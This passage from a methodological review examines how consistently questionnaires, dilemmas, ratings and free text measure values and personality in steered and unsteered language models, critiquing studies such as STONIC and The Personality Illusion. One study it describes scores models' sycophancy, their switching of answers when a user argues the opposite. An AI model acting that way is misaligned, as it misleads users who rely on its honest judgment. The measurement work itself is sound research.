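The weights a and b show how much the score depends on the value and on the format. In the fullest version, the value factors can correlate with one another, and so can the format factors. For three values and three instruments, it estimates 33 quantities from the 45 variances and covariances of the nine scores.

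According to Marsh and colleagues, this version often fails to reach a solution or produces impossible results such as negative error variances, even on data simulated to fit it. Simpler versions are more stable but need stronger assumptions. One assumes the formats are uncorrelated, which would be wrong in the second matrix because the same impairment affects both surveys. Another leaves out the factor for one of the formats. Experts disagree about which version is best.

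Marsh and colleagues instead estimate error-free correlations from the individual items and then test Campbell and Fiske's criteria on those. They demonstrate this method on data from 18,047 school students. A developer with only 40 steering conditions would probably learn more from the matrix itself, with confidence intervals for the differences between correlations. The developer should also avoid putting all ten best-worst scores into a factor model, because the scores sum to zero.

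### Four meanings of "consistent"

A correlation across conditions tests only one kind of agreement. Researchers might also call two instruments consistent if their steering effects have the same sign, are similar in size relative to the available range, or form similar profiles across values. The invented results below show how two instruments can agree in some of these ways but not others. PVQ scores run from 1 to 6, and dilemma scores are the percentage of times the model picked the option for a value when that option was available.

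| Condition | PVQ B | PVQ T | PVQ P | Dilemmas B | Dilemmas T | Dilemmas P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 50% | 30% | 12% |
| Prompt defining benevolence | 5.4 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 52% | 30% | 12% |
| Benevolent persona | 5.1 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 56% | 29% | 11% |
| Benevolence vector | 4.8 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 60% | 28% | 9% |

Benevolence rises on both instruments in all three steered conditions, so both indicate that each intervention worked. Matching signs are the weakest kind of agreement, because a two-point rise in the dilemmas counts the same as a ten-point one.

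Only the vector has the same relative effect on the PVQ and the dilemmas. The unsteered model has 1.5 points of room left on the PVQ and 50 percentage points on the dilemmas. The vector uses 20% of that room on both, while the prompt uses 60% on the PVQ but only 4% on the dilemmas, and the persona uses 40% and 12%.

Tests that agree should put the steering conditions in the same order. The prompt ranks first and the vector last on the PVQ, but the vector ranks first and the prompt last on the dilemmas. A developer choosing between steering methods would reach opposite conclusions from the two tests.

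In every row, both instruments rank benevolence first, tradition second and power last, and the profile correlation is about .99. But it is also .99 for the unsteered model, so it mostly reflects priorities the model had before steering and provides little evidence about the steering effect. Correlating the changes in each value would be more informative, although it would still ignore their overall size.

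The right kind of agreement depends on the purpose of the test. A developer who only wants to know whether a prompt pushes a model in the right direction can check whether the instruments agree on the sign of the change, but one who wants to pick the best of several prompts needs the instruments to give the same ranking.

### Stable rankings and shifting scores in twenty models

The difference between ordering and size also appears in real data. In September 2026, Didenko and colleagues tested twenty models on GYROval, their own set of short scenarios, each with two defensible options. Half the scenarios set obedience against the emancipative values of personal freedom and equality, and the other half set religious authority against a secular outlook. A model's score is the share of its answers that favor the emancipative or secular side.

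The researchers varied the model's role and the theme of the scenario. On average, models chose the emancipative or secular option 79.7% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour and 57.3% of the time when acting as an agent for a user, a gap of 22.4 percentage points. Scores also differed by 20.7 percentage points between the lowest-scoring theme, science, and the highest, family.

The ranking of the models was more stable. The models' rankings in different roles correlated at .65 on average on the emancipative scenarios and .35 on the secular ones. If role had made no difference, the correlations would have been about .80 and .56, rather than 1, because each role used different scenarios. Both results are better than chance, but a correlation of .35 means that many models could still change rank considerably between roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was first or second in every role, while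 T-lite ranged from 4th to 19th on the emancipative scenarios.

Answering habits may also have made the rankings look more stable than they were. The researchers kept the options in the same order throughout the main test, and the emancipative or secular option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where they could identify it from its wording. A model that favoured the second option would therefore have scored high in every role. A pilot study found no substantial order effects, but the records no longer include its sample size or results.

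These shifts matter for steering because questionnaires and dilemmas also put the model in different roles. A developer should therefore compare how steering changes the scores on each instrument, rather than comparing the raw scores.

### Running out of room on the scale

Steering effects are hard to compare when the unsteered model already scores near the top. Suppose benevolence rises from 5.6 to 5.8 on the six-point PVQ. That is 4% of the scale's range, but half of the room left for improvement. On a best-worst survey, the same steering might raise benevolence from .20 to .80.

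The PVQ could not have recorded a rise of more than 0.4, however strong the steering was, so the raw changes alone don't establish that the steering affected forced choices but not ratings.

Dividing each change by the room left on the scale makes the scores easier to compare, but it also magnifies noise. If a model starts at 5.9 on a scale that ends at 6, a random change of 0.05 uses half the remaining room. The calculation also treats a move from 5.8 to 6.0 as equal to a move from 3.0 to 6.0, because both use all the remaining room, but a rating scale can't establish that they are equal.

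Ceilings also lower correlations, because conditions that differ in strength get nearly the same score. Campbell and Fiske warn that this is especially misleading when it affects some traits more than others. If a model starts with high benevolence and low power scores, the instruments could agree well on power and poorly on benevolence, even if they were all equally valid for both. A developer can reduce the problem by also steering the model away from benevolence, where the score has more room to move, or by choosing a target that starts near the middle of the scale.

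### What counts as a case

Testing whether two instruments correlate requires models that differ in the trait being measured, and unsteered models may not differ enough. After separating out response bias, Meyer and colleagues found that models clustered near the middle of the scale on all five personality traits. If models barely differ in benevolence, random error makes up much of the variation in their scores, so two good instruments can correlate poorly.

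Reliability is the variance of the true scores divided by the total variance. If true benevolence scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 across unsteered models, and random error has the same standard deviation, reliability is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.04), or 0.50. If steering spreads the true scores to a standard deviation of 0.6, reliability rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.04), or 0.90, without any change to the instrument.

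Steering at several strengths makes the scores vary, but if the steering always targets the same value, scores for different values may vary together. For example, if every condition raises benevolence and lowers power, PVQ benevolence scores may correlate at .90 with best-worst benevolence scores and at −.90 with best-worst power scores. The developer then can't tell whether the PVQ measures benevolence in particular or just the general effect of the steering. Steering toward several values lets their scores vary separately, but the correlations then partly reflect which targets the developer chose, so they can't be compared directly with correlations between people.

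Meyer and colleagues treat each model in its default state as one respondent, which suits a question about differences between models, although they leave open what should count as an individual model. For a question about steering, each steering condition should count as one respondent. A developer who steers several models should correlate steering effects rather than raw scores, since differences between the unsteered models could otherwise produce much of the agreement. With only one model, raw scores and steering effects give the same correlation, because the developer subtracts the same baseline from every condition.

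Rewording a prompt or changing the random seed doesn't create another case. Didenko and colleagues ran most of their models 30 times on 225 scenarios, which gave 6,750 answers per model. But the answers to the same scenario were almost always identical, with a typical within-scenario correlation of .985. The standard adjustment divides the number of answers by 1 + .985 × (30 − 1), or about 29.6, leaving the equivalent of about 228 independent answers. Didenko and colleagues therefore averaged the repeats and treated each scenario as one case. Contreras ran 25 models 30 times each and treated the sample size as 25.

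If the developer with 40 conditions used five wordings and ten seeds in each, they would have 2,000 rows of scores. Treating these rows as independent would lower the threshold for a significant correlation from about .31 to .04, so even very weak agreement would count as significant. They should average the 50 scores in each condition, which reduces random error but leaves the sample size at 40.

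Even 40 overstates the number of independent conditions, because they come from only eight combinations of target and steering method, and five strengths of the same benevolence vector are likely to have similar side effects. Desai and colleagues faced a similar problem with related models and calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole model families. The developer could resample whole combinations in the same way, but eight are too few for a dependable interval. Didenko and colleagues cite a common minimum of about 50 groups for a related method. Adding target values or models would therefore improve the test more than adding strengths of the same vector.

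## Questionnaire scores compared with choices and free text

A model's priorities can look quite different on value surveys, dilemmas and open questions even without steering. A developer needs to know how large that difference usually is, because two instruments that give different results for a steered model may have done so before steering too.

### Self-ratings and dilemma choices

Huang and colleagues gave the 40-item PVQ and their Reddit dilemmas to ten models, five from US companies (including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and five from Chinese ones (including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5). They ran the PVQ ten times in each of five wordings, shuffled the portraits every time and centred the scores. They also recruited 55 people born and living in the United States, 47 of whom passed the attention checks. Each person filled in the PVQ and then answered at least 107 dilemmas.

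The researchers compared each group's average PVQ profile with its average profile on the dilemmas. The two profiles correlated at .32 for the models and .41 for the people. Huang and colleagues call this a "knowledge-action gap", meaning that models and people endorse values they don't follow when they have to choose.

The models agreed with one another much more closely. On the dilemmas, every pair of models correlated at .99 or higher. On the PVQ, all pairs correlated above .85 except those with Gemini, which averaged .70. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −.79 to .98, but the average of all 47 people's choices correlated at .99 with the models' choices.

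One simple explanation for that last figure is that some values make for better advice. In the dilemma about the separated parents, most people would probably think it sensible to propose a meeting about the agreement, whatever their values. Using one's position as a parent to insist on being consulted sounds more likely to start a fight. If the language models that wrote the options often made the power option domineering, nearly everyone would avoid it, and the scores would depend on the quality of the options as well as the respondent's priorities.

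The wide range among people suggests that the dilemmas can still detect individual differences, but part of that range is noise. When people saw the same dilemma twice with the options in a different order, they gave the same answer only 69.4% of the time.

The similarity of the models also limits what the study can show about agreement between instruments, because ten models with almost the same dilemma profile provide little more evidence than one.

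### Choosing for a value and acting as someone who holds it

Huang and colleagues then steered four of the models by prompt. Each prompt included a target value's name, its definition and the PVQ's descriptions of it as examples. In one condition, they told the model to pick the option that best reflected the value, and in the other, they told it to answer as a person who strongly holds the value. The models answered all 15,000 items with five wordings of each prompt.

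When asked to pick the option that fitted the value, the models chose correctly 88.7% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing. They did worst on benevolence and achievement, at about 83.5%. Accuracy fell when they had to act as someone who held the value, and Gemini's fell the most, by 3.9% on average and by 6.6% for achievement. Huang and colleagues call this role-play resistance and treat it as further evidence that models can identify which action fits a value but are less likely to take it.

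The drop is statistically significant but small compared with the effect of the prompt itself. Even in the role-play condition, the models picked the target option about 85% of the time or more on average. Some of their other choices may also have been reasonable, since someone who cares a great deal about achievement might still put a three-year-old's feelings first. However, one of the wordings told the model to ignore general ethics.

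Huang and colleagues also report drops in accuracy of up to 10% on the dilemmas that a model had answered correctly in the first condition. This probably overstates the effect of role-play, because accuracy on those dilemmas starts at 100% by construction and almost any change of wording would lower it.

The experiment shows that a steering prompt can greatly change a model's dilemma choices. It doesn't show whether PVQ scores would have shown the same change, because the researchers did not give the models the PVQ again under the steering prompts.

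### Value Portrait and its link to the PVQ

Language models wrote an action for each value in the dilemmas. Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with GPT-4o in *Value Portrait*, but only 11.25% of the responses matched the value they were meant to express. They used people's own values to determine the labels instead.

Han and colleagues started with 104 everyday queries, some from conversations with chatbots and some from Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby. GPT-4o wrote five varied responses to each, 520 in total. The researchers then asked 681 people to fill in the 21-item PVQ and to rate how similar the responses were to their own thoughts, using the PVQ's six-point scale. About 46 people rated each response. A response became a benevolence item if its ratings correlated at .3 or more with the raters' benevolence scores on the PVQ. A model takes the test by rating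 the same responses, and the researchers gave it to 44 models and to a version of GPT-4o that they steered by prompt.

With this method, nobody has to guess which value a response expresses. But Han and colleagues used only responses whose ratings tracked PVQ scores, which partly builds in the link to the PVQ. Agreement between Value Portrait and the PVQ in the people who supplied the ratings is therefore not independent evidence of convergent validity. The selection didn't involve models, so the two instruments could still disagree about a model.

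Some of the labels are also likely to be wrong. The researchers calculated 5,200 correlations with Schwartz values (520 responses times ten values). With 46 raters, about 2% of unrelated pairs would correlate above .3 by chance, or roughly 110 pairs. The final set has 286 value labels, so chance could account for more than a third of them.

### Self-ratings and the probability of a response

A model can rate a response as very much like its own thoughts without being likely to write it. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, therefore measured how likely models were to write the Value Portrait responses. They gave eight open models each query as an ordinary message and calculated the log-probability of each of its five responses, the logarithm of the probability that the model would write exactly that text. They then averaged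 the log-probabilities of the responses labelled with each value and ranked the ten values by these averages.

They compared these rankings with the models' self-ratings on the 40-item and 21-item PVQ. They did the same for the Big Five personality traits, using the 44-item and 10-item Big Five Inventory (BFI). The table shows the average rank correlations under two ways of scoring a response.

| Comparison | Total log-probability | Average per token |
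|---|---|---|
| PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 | .74 | .74 |
| Response probability and PVQ-40 | .31 | −.04 |
| Response probability and PVQ-21 | .28 | −.16 |
| BFI-44 and BFI-10 | .77 | .77 |
| Response probability and BFI-44 | .26 | .17 |
| Response probability and BFI-10 | .11 | .14 |

In every case, the two questionnaires agreed with each other much more than either agreed with the response probabilities. The results varied widely between models, from .72 for Qwen2.5-72B to −.08 for Qwen3-30B on the PVQ-40. Qwen3-30B gave five of the ten values the maximum score of 6, so its self-ratings could not rank those five.

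The result also depends on whether responses are scored by their total log-probability or by their average per token. Tokens are words or parts of words, and every extra token lowers the total. Suppose one response has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.5, and another has 120 tokens with an average of −1.4. The totals are −150 and −168, so the shorter response scores higher on the total and the longer one scores higher per token. If the benevolence responses happen to be short, scoring by the total favours benevolence.

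Song and colleagues use the total as their main measure because it reflects the probability of the whole response. That choice is reasonable, but it lowers the average correlation with the PVQ-40 from .31 to −.04. Agreement is low under both rules, although whether there is any depends on the rule used.

Song and colleagues also looked at individual items. On the PVQ-40, the value an item was meant to measure explained an average of 53% of the variation in a model's ratings, compared with 23% expected by chance. For the response probabilities, it explained no more than chance. They argue that models look consistent on the PVQ because they recognise what each portrait is about. When asked whether an item measured a given value or trait, the models did well on the PVQ-40 (a mean F1 score of .69, where 1 is perfect) and very poorly on Value Portrait (.09).

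They tested this explanation by rewriting the items to make the target less obvious. The share of variation that the target explained fell from 49% to 24% on the BFI-44 but only from 53% to 43% on the PVQ-40, where the change was not statistically significant (p = .078). Recognition therefore seems to explain much of the consistency for personality and perhaps some of it for values.

Weak labels could also explain why the response probabilities showed no pattern. Song and colleagues checked this by assigning labels using half of the human raters and testing them on the other half. The labels explained 8.4% of the variation in the held-out raters' ratings, compared with 2.3% by chance, and 2.2% of the variation in the models' probabilities. The labels therefore carry some information that the models' probabilities don't reflect, but they explain little even of people's ratings. The test also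 compares different measures: people's explicit ratings and the probability that a model writes a particular text. A closer comparison would have the same model rate, choose and write in the same situation.

### One situation in three formats

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *STONIC* with 5,144 situations, 104 from Value Portrait and the rest from three collections of dilemmas about AI risk, daily life and moral choices. In each situation, a model rated every prewritten response separately, chose between pairs of them in both orders, and wrote its own short answer without seeing any of them. The models also took the PVQ-40.

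The researchers tested 35 configurations, each a single model with fixed settings. Fifteen were base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, and many of these failed to answer in the required format.

Ratings and choices can be compared without value labels by checking whether a model chooses the response it rated higher. The median configuration did so about 70% of the time, with ties in the ratings counted as half. All 17 configurations with usable data were above the 50% expected by chance in all four collections, and ten also met the researchers' stricter requirements for reporting an effect.

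To get value profiles, the researchers used a language model as a scorer to judge which values the written responses and the models' own answers supported or opposed. The table shows the rank correlations between a configuration's profiles in different formats.

| Profiles compared | Configurations | Median correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 17 | .73 | −.38 to .95 |
| Ratings and free text | 18 | .43 | −.48 to .66 |
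| Choices and free text | 23 | .50 | .13 to .70 |
| PVQ-40 and free text | 14 | .037 | −.18 to .46 |

The .73 probably overstates the agreement between ratings and choices. Both profiles use the scorer's labels for the same written responses, so if the scorer wrongly labels a response as security, the error affects both profiles similarly. Free text needs new labels, which removes this source of agreement.

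Agreement also looks weaker in individual situations than in overall profiles. Chetvergov and colleagues measured how closely the values in a model's free-text answers matched the values it favoured when rating responses. On a scale where 1 means identical profiles, the match was only .07 higher when the answer and ratings came from the same situation than when one came from a randomly chosen situation. A model's ratings therefore indicate something about the values it tends to write about, but very little about which ones will appear in a particular answer.

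The models did strongly prefer their own answers when they later chose between them and the written responses. The score was the share of comparisons in which a model chose its own answer in both orders, minus the share in which it chose the written response in both. The median was .79 among the 17 configurations that met the reporting requirements. For example, a model would score .79 if it chose its own answer in both orders 85% of the time, chose the written response in both 6% of the time, and changed its choice with the order in the remaining 9%. This is good evidence that the models' choices are consistent with what they write, but it may have little to do with values, because a model might prefer its own answer for its style or because it fits the situation better.

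#### GLM-4.7 on a divorce question

One configuration, GLM-4.7-Flash, gave three different results in a Value Portrait situation about a divorce. When it rated the five responses separately, it gave the highest score, 4.5 out of 6, to one about personal growth and building a support network. When it compared the responses in pairs, it chose a different one in all eight of that response's comparisons (four opponents, each in both orders). When it wrote its own answer, it recommended seeing a divorce attorney, making a plan and gathering resources to regain control.

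The reversal between rating and choosing could happen even if the model's priorities stayed the same. If it rated the two responses almost equally, a small difference in how it processed them side by side could change which one it chose. The free-text answer is harder to compare because the model could recommend something that none of the written responses offered.

Even before any steering, GLM-4.7-Flash's overall profiles also differed between formats. Stimulation and benevolence ranked highest in its ratings, self-direction and benevolence in its choices, and security and achievement in its free text.

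#### Why no configuration passed the coverage rule

Chetvergov and colleagues decided in advance to treat a profile comparison as confirmed only if each of the four collections had at least 80% usable cases and at least 80 usable situations. They applied these minimums to every collection so that a strong result in one could not make up for missing data in another.

None of the 35 configurations passed it for any profile comparison, mainly because the scorer found no value in 46.9% of the free answers. The researchers counted these answers as missing, and even the best configuration had a usable score for only 78% of its free text.

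The correlations in the table are therefore provisional estimates. Failing the rule doesn't show that the formats disagree, because the scorer may have missed a value that the model expressed clearly. Chetvergov and colleagues examined eight answers in which their main scorer found no value and another scorer found a strong one. All eight answers explicitly stated a value. The researchers chose these answers because the scorers disagreed, so the check doesn't show how often the main scorer misses a value.

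### The scorer changes the profile

The main scorer first extracts statements that express a value, then uses a model called ValueLlama to judge whether each statement supports or opposes particular values. When Chetvergov and colleagues ran the same extracted statements through a different classifier, DeBERTa, universalism moved from ninth place to first in the average profile. The median correlation between the two scorers' profiles was .39, slightly lower than the .43 between ratings and free text, even though both scorers used the same answers.

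Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because DeBERTa detects whether a value is present, while ValueLlama also measures whether the text supports it. An answer that warns against seeking power would count toward power under DeBERTa and against it under ValueLlama.

The researchers also asked three people to label the values in 200 of the answers. The three agreed only moderately (a kappa of .415, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The table compares each scorer with the majority of the three. The match is the probability that the scorer gives a higher score to a value the majority found in an answer than to one they did not, so guessing would get .50.

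| Scorer | Answers | Match with people |
|---|---|---|
| FULCRA | 91 | .893 |
| DeBERTa on extracted statements | 200 | .784 |
| ValueLlama on extracted statements | 200 | .585 |

ValueLlama did worst, though its designers did not train it to detect whether a value is present. FULCRA, a model that scores all ten values at once, did best. However, it found several values in 95.7% of all the free answers, and its top two scores were usually almost tied. It may therefore be good at detecting that an answer involves benevolence, for example, but poor at judging whether benevolence is the main value.

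Han and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about text labels. They showed people texts from ValueNet and FULCRA, two datasets of value-labelled texts, and asked how similar each text was to their own thoughts. Only 5% of the ValueNet labels and 10% of the FULCRA labels matched the values of the people who identified with the text. Matching readers' values is a demanding standard, because a text can clearly express benevolence without appealing especially to benevolent people. Still, the results suggest that a scorer measures the values a text appears to express, which may differ from the values of someone who would agree with it.

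For a steered model, the direction of an effect may be more reliable than the ranking of values. Across four comparisons between scorers, the similarity between a configuration's ratings and its free text kept the same sign in at least 94% of cases. A developer could score the free text with two scorers before and after steering, and trust a rise in benevolence more if it appears in both sets of scores.

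### Is there a gap between knowing and acting?

Huang and colleagues attribute the low correlations to models endorsing values on the PVQ that they fail to act on. The correlations could also be low because there are only ten values to compare, or because the instruments measure different things.

A correlation across ten values is very imprecise. The standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −.39 to .79 for the models' correlation of .32, and from −.30 to .83 for the people's .41. These intervals are rough, because the ten values are neither independent nor a random sample, but they are too wide to tell whether the two correlations differ. Adding more dilemmas wouldn't help much, since the number of values would stay the same.

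A single value can also greatly change the correlation between two instruments. If they rank ten values in the same order, except that one value moves from first to last, the rank correlation drops from 1 to .45. In the data from Chetvergov and colleagues, universalism ranks second in the average PVQ-40 profile and ninth in the average free-text profile. The two profiles correlate at about .15 with universalism and .37 without it.

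But imprecision can't explain everything. Song and colleagues accept that ten-value profiles are too small to test individually, so they tested the pattern across their eight models. In all eight, the two versions of the PVQ agreed with each other more than with the response probabilities (p = .004).

In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared the PVQ-40 profiles of ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Pro, with the models' free-text answers to conflicts between opposing values, which GPT-4o scored. Benevolence and tradition were relatively more important in the conflicts than in the questionnaire for all ten models, while universalism was less important for eight. On average, 7.8 of the ten models moved in the same direction on each value, compared with about 6.2 if each had moved at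 random. The models aren't independent, and GPT-4o judged all of them, but random error is unlikely to produce such a regular pattern.

A consistent difference could still come from the instruments. In the study by Huang and colleagues, most of the PVQ prompts asked how much a portrait was like the model, while the dilemma prompts asked for the best or most appropriate action in someone else's situation. A person might care a lot about tradition and still not recommend it to a stranger on Reddit. Their advice would differ from their personal priorities, but they would not be failing to act on either.

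Situations also differ in which values they bring up. The scorer in *STONIC* found universalism in only 4.5% of free answers, but those answers almost always supported it (average .96 on a scale from −1 to 1). Universalism ranked ninth mainly because it rarely came up. The PVQ doesn't depend on a situation to bring up a value, because it has portraits for every value.

A study of people provides similar evidence. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), 65 Vietnamese participants answered ten questions from the World Values Survey and 30 forced-choice scenarios, three matched to each question. For some questions, participants' answers were not significantly related to their choices in the matching scenarios. The researchers attribute this to those scenarios capturing broader value orientations than the questions did. For instance, one question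 was about priorities for the country, while its scenarios were about choices in a person's own life. The study could also have missed weak relationships because it had so few participants and only three scenarios per question.

Models usually choose the responses they rate highly when the situation and the responses stay the same, which is the best evidence against a general gap between what they endorse and what they choose. Agreement between ratings and choices was 70%, and it should have been closer to 50% if there were such a gap. Agreement almost disappears when the PVQ's general portraits are compared with free text about specific situations. That comparison changes the content, the response format and the scoring all at once, so it can't show that the model fails to act on its values. A gap could still appear when a model acts as an agent with real consequences.

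Even if two instruments mainly measure different things and their profile correlation is low, they could show similar steering effects. For example, if universalism rarely comes up in a situation, the steered and unsteered models both score lower on it by a similar amount. Much of that difference between instruments therefore cancels when the unsteered score is subtracted from the steered one.

Song and colleagues partly test this idea with four pairs of models, each a base model and its instruction-tuned version. In Value Portrait, instruction tuning changed the ten values in much the same way across the four pairs (an average similarity of .78, where 1 means the same pattern of change). But within each pair, those changes did not match the changes on the PVQ-40 (−.10), so the subtraction did not bring the two instruments into agreement. The test is limited because the probability measure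 has the problems with length and labels described above, and because instruction tuning doesn't aim at a single value.

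## Persona prompts that move inventories more than behaviour

Subtracting a model's unsteered score removes constant differences between two instruments, but it doesn't help if steering changes only one of the scores. Most tests of this have used persona prompts, and most concern personality rather than values. Their results seem to conflict. In one large study, persona prompts changed questionnaire scores and written posts together, but in another they changed questionnaire scores and hardly affected behaviour.

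### Two inventories and 1,250 simulated respondents

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave 18 models the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item BFI, two inventories of the Big Five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

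To get many respondents from one model, the researchers put a short biography before each item. One biography describes someone who likes mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter. They combined 50 biographies with five wordings of the instructions and five of the response scale to get 1,250 simulated respondents per model. They put each item in a separate prompt, so earlier answers could not influence later ones.

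The researchers then built a multitrait-multimethod matrix and checked whether correlations between the inventories were, on average, at least .40 higher for the same trait than for different traits. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Same trait | Different traits (average size) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | .90 | .39 | .51 |
| GPT-4o | .90 | .42 | .48 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | .87 | .46 | .41 |
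| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .84 | .56 | .28 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | .82 | .43 | .39 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | .80 | .40 | .40 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | .59 | .44 | .15 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | .28 | .19 | .09 |
| PaLM 62B (base) | .05 | .29 | −.24 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | .00 | .02 | −.02 |

The inventories agreed well in the larger instruction-tuned models and not at all in the base models. All of these models are old as of late 2026, since the newest, GPT-4o, dates from 2024.

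The correlations between different traits are a reason for caution. In people, the Big Five correlate only weakly with one another, but here the average is around .4 even for the best models. For GPT-3.5 Turbo it is .56, so a good deal of its same-trait correlation of .84 comes from something common to all the traits. A tendency to give socially desirable answers could produce this pattern.

The two methods are also very similar, since both ask for ratings of short self-descriptions. By Campbell and Fiske's definition, agreement between them is closer to reliability than to validity. The 1,250 respondents also share only 50 biographies. The rest of the variation comes from wordings used with both inventories, so a wording that pushed a model toward high ratings could raise the correlation between their scores.

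### Nine levels of a trait

Serapio-García and colleagues next steered twelve of the models with prompts that set a trait at one of nine levels. The prompts used 104 adjectives that mark the low or high end of a trait, such as "silent" and "talkative" for extraversion, with qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" to set the level. Combining five traits, nine levels and 50 biographies gave 2,250 prompts.

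In eleven of the twelve models, the prompted level and the IPIP-NEO score had an average rank correlation of at least .80. Between the lowest and highest levels, the median score moved by 3.67 points out of a possible 4 for Flan-PaLM 540B, but by only 0.78 for Mistral 7B Instruct. Scores for the other traits stayed fairly stable.

The researchers used only the IPIP-NEO in this part of the study. The correlations of up to .90 between the inventories come from models with different biographies, so they don't show whether the BFI would have recorded the same steering effects.

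Questionnaires might agree with one another just because they share a method. To check for this, Serapio-García and colleagues had four models write social media posts under the same 2,250 prompts and used a separate tool, Apply Magic Sauce, to infer personality from the text. The inferred traits correlated with the IPIP-NEO scores at .67 on average, compared with .38 in an earlier study of people.

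That comparison makes the models look better than it should. The prompts pushed them from one extreme of each trait to the other, and few people are as extreme as a prompt like "extremely silent" describes. This wider range strengthens the models' correlation.

The prompt could also account for nearly all the agreement. If the prompted level correlates at .90 with the questionnaire score and at .75 with the trait inferred from the posts, the two measures will correlate at about .90 × .75 = .68 even if nothing else connects them. The comparison is rough because the .67 also covers prompts that targeted other traits. But the developer may learn nothing about the posts from the questionnaire that they didn't already know from writing the prompt.

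This result is still useful for steering because it shows that the persona affected free text as well as ratings, and developers often want to change the text.

### A moral dilemma and a card game

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared questionnaires with tasks adapted from psychology experiments. They tested 12 instruction-tuned models, from Qwen2.5 1.5B to Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Many of these are newer than the models in the first study, but they have also been overtaken by later models.

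Even without steering, the models' self-ratings were poor guides to their behaviour. Across five tasks, about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The researchers then used persona prompts for agreeableness and for self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and work toward goals. One prompt was "You are a character who is disciplined, persistent, goal-oriented." They used three prompt templates, each with three sets of adjectives, and the comparison runs used a default prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant".

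Each persona had a matching task:

- For agreeableness, the model answered yes or no to a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user arguing for the opposite answer. Its sycophancy score was how often it switched.
- For self-regulation, the model played a text version of the Columbia Card Task. It chose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and that a bad card costs points and ends the game. Turning over more cards counts as taking more risk.

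Han, Kocielnik and colleagues used logistic regression to test whether a model's scores predicted which prompt it had received. For a coefficient b, each one-standard-deviation increase in the score multiplies the odds that the model had the persona by e^b. The ranges below cover the three templates.

| Persona | Score | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Self-rated agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 | 37 to 81 |
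| Agreeable | Sycophancy | −0.05 to 0.32 | 0.95 to 1.4 |
| Self-regulated | Self-rated self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 | 9 to 18 |
| Self-regulated | Risk-taking | −0.14 to 0.20 | 0.87 to 1.2 |

Both personas were easy to detect from the self-ratings but barely detectable from behaviour. The only significant behavioural result was for sycophancy under one template. The self-ratings weren't very specific, though, since the self-regulation persona had a larger coefficient for conscientiousness (4.2 to 4.8) than for self-regulation.

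These coefficients measure how easy a persona is to detect, not how far a score moved. A small change that happens in every run can produce a large coefficient. The self-report regressions also included six trait scores, while the behavioural ones included only one. The coefficients therefore don't show that the personas affected self-ratings ten or twenty times as much as behaviour.

Another problem with the card game is that the prompt tells the model to maximise its points. Suppose 29 cards earn 10 points each and three cost 25. After 21 good cards, eight good and three bad ones remain. Another card is worth turning over, because 8 × 10 = 80 is more than 3 × 25 = 75. After 22 good cards it isn't, because 7 × 10 = 70 is less than 75. A model that can do this calculation should choose 22 with or without a disciplined persona. If it does, its answer shows that it followed the instructions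 but reveals little about whether the persona worked.

The dilemma is a better test, but an agreeable character doesn't have to give way. A compassionate one might keep opposing a decision that would hurt another person.

### Tolkien characters and beggars

*Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024), later published in PLOS ONE, found a similarly weak link for values. It tested 21 models from families such as Llama 2, Mixtral and GPT-3.5. Each model played 60 characters from Tolkien's fiction. After a short conversation on an unrelated topic such as chess or grammar, the character answered an item from the 40-item PVQ. In a separate task, the character decided how many coins, from 0 to 10, to give each of 100 beggars.

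In the most stable models, characters with higher scores for benevolence and universalism donated more, and those with higher scores for power and achievement donated less. But the correlations were small. Even for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, the most stable model on the PVQ, the correlation between benevolence and donations was below .3.

Unstable scores probably explain much of this weakness. When the topic of conversation changed, the rank order of Mixtral's characters on a value correlated at only .43 with their earlier order, and the rank order of their donations at .31. If these figures are treated as reliabilities, the highest correlation to expect is about √(.43 × .31) = .37, so a correlation just under .3 would be fairly close to the maximum. This maximum is approximate because the .43 is an average over ten values and the researchers compared PVQ scores and donations after the same conversation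 topic.

The characters also became less distinct as conversations got longer. Mixtral's stability on the PVQ fell from .42 after three messages to .15 after 43. According to the published version of *Stick to your role!*, the model's answers drifted from the characters toward a more neutral set of values. A questionnaire given at the start of a conversation may therefore overstate how strongly a persona affects later choices.

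These models are now mainly of historical interest, and later work only partly updates the result. The Flowers Team's *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard* measures stability in more recent models, but only with two questionnaires, the PVQ and the SVS. Didenko and colleagues cite a study by Shen and colleagues that correlated the weight a model gave to a value with its ratings of matching actions. The correlations were roughly .1 to .3, and several were non-significant or negative.

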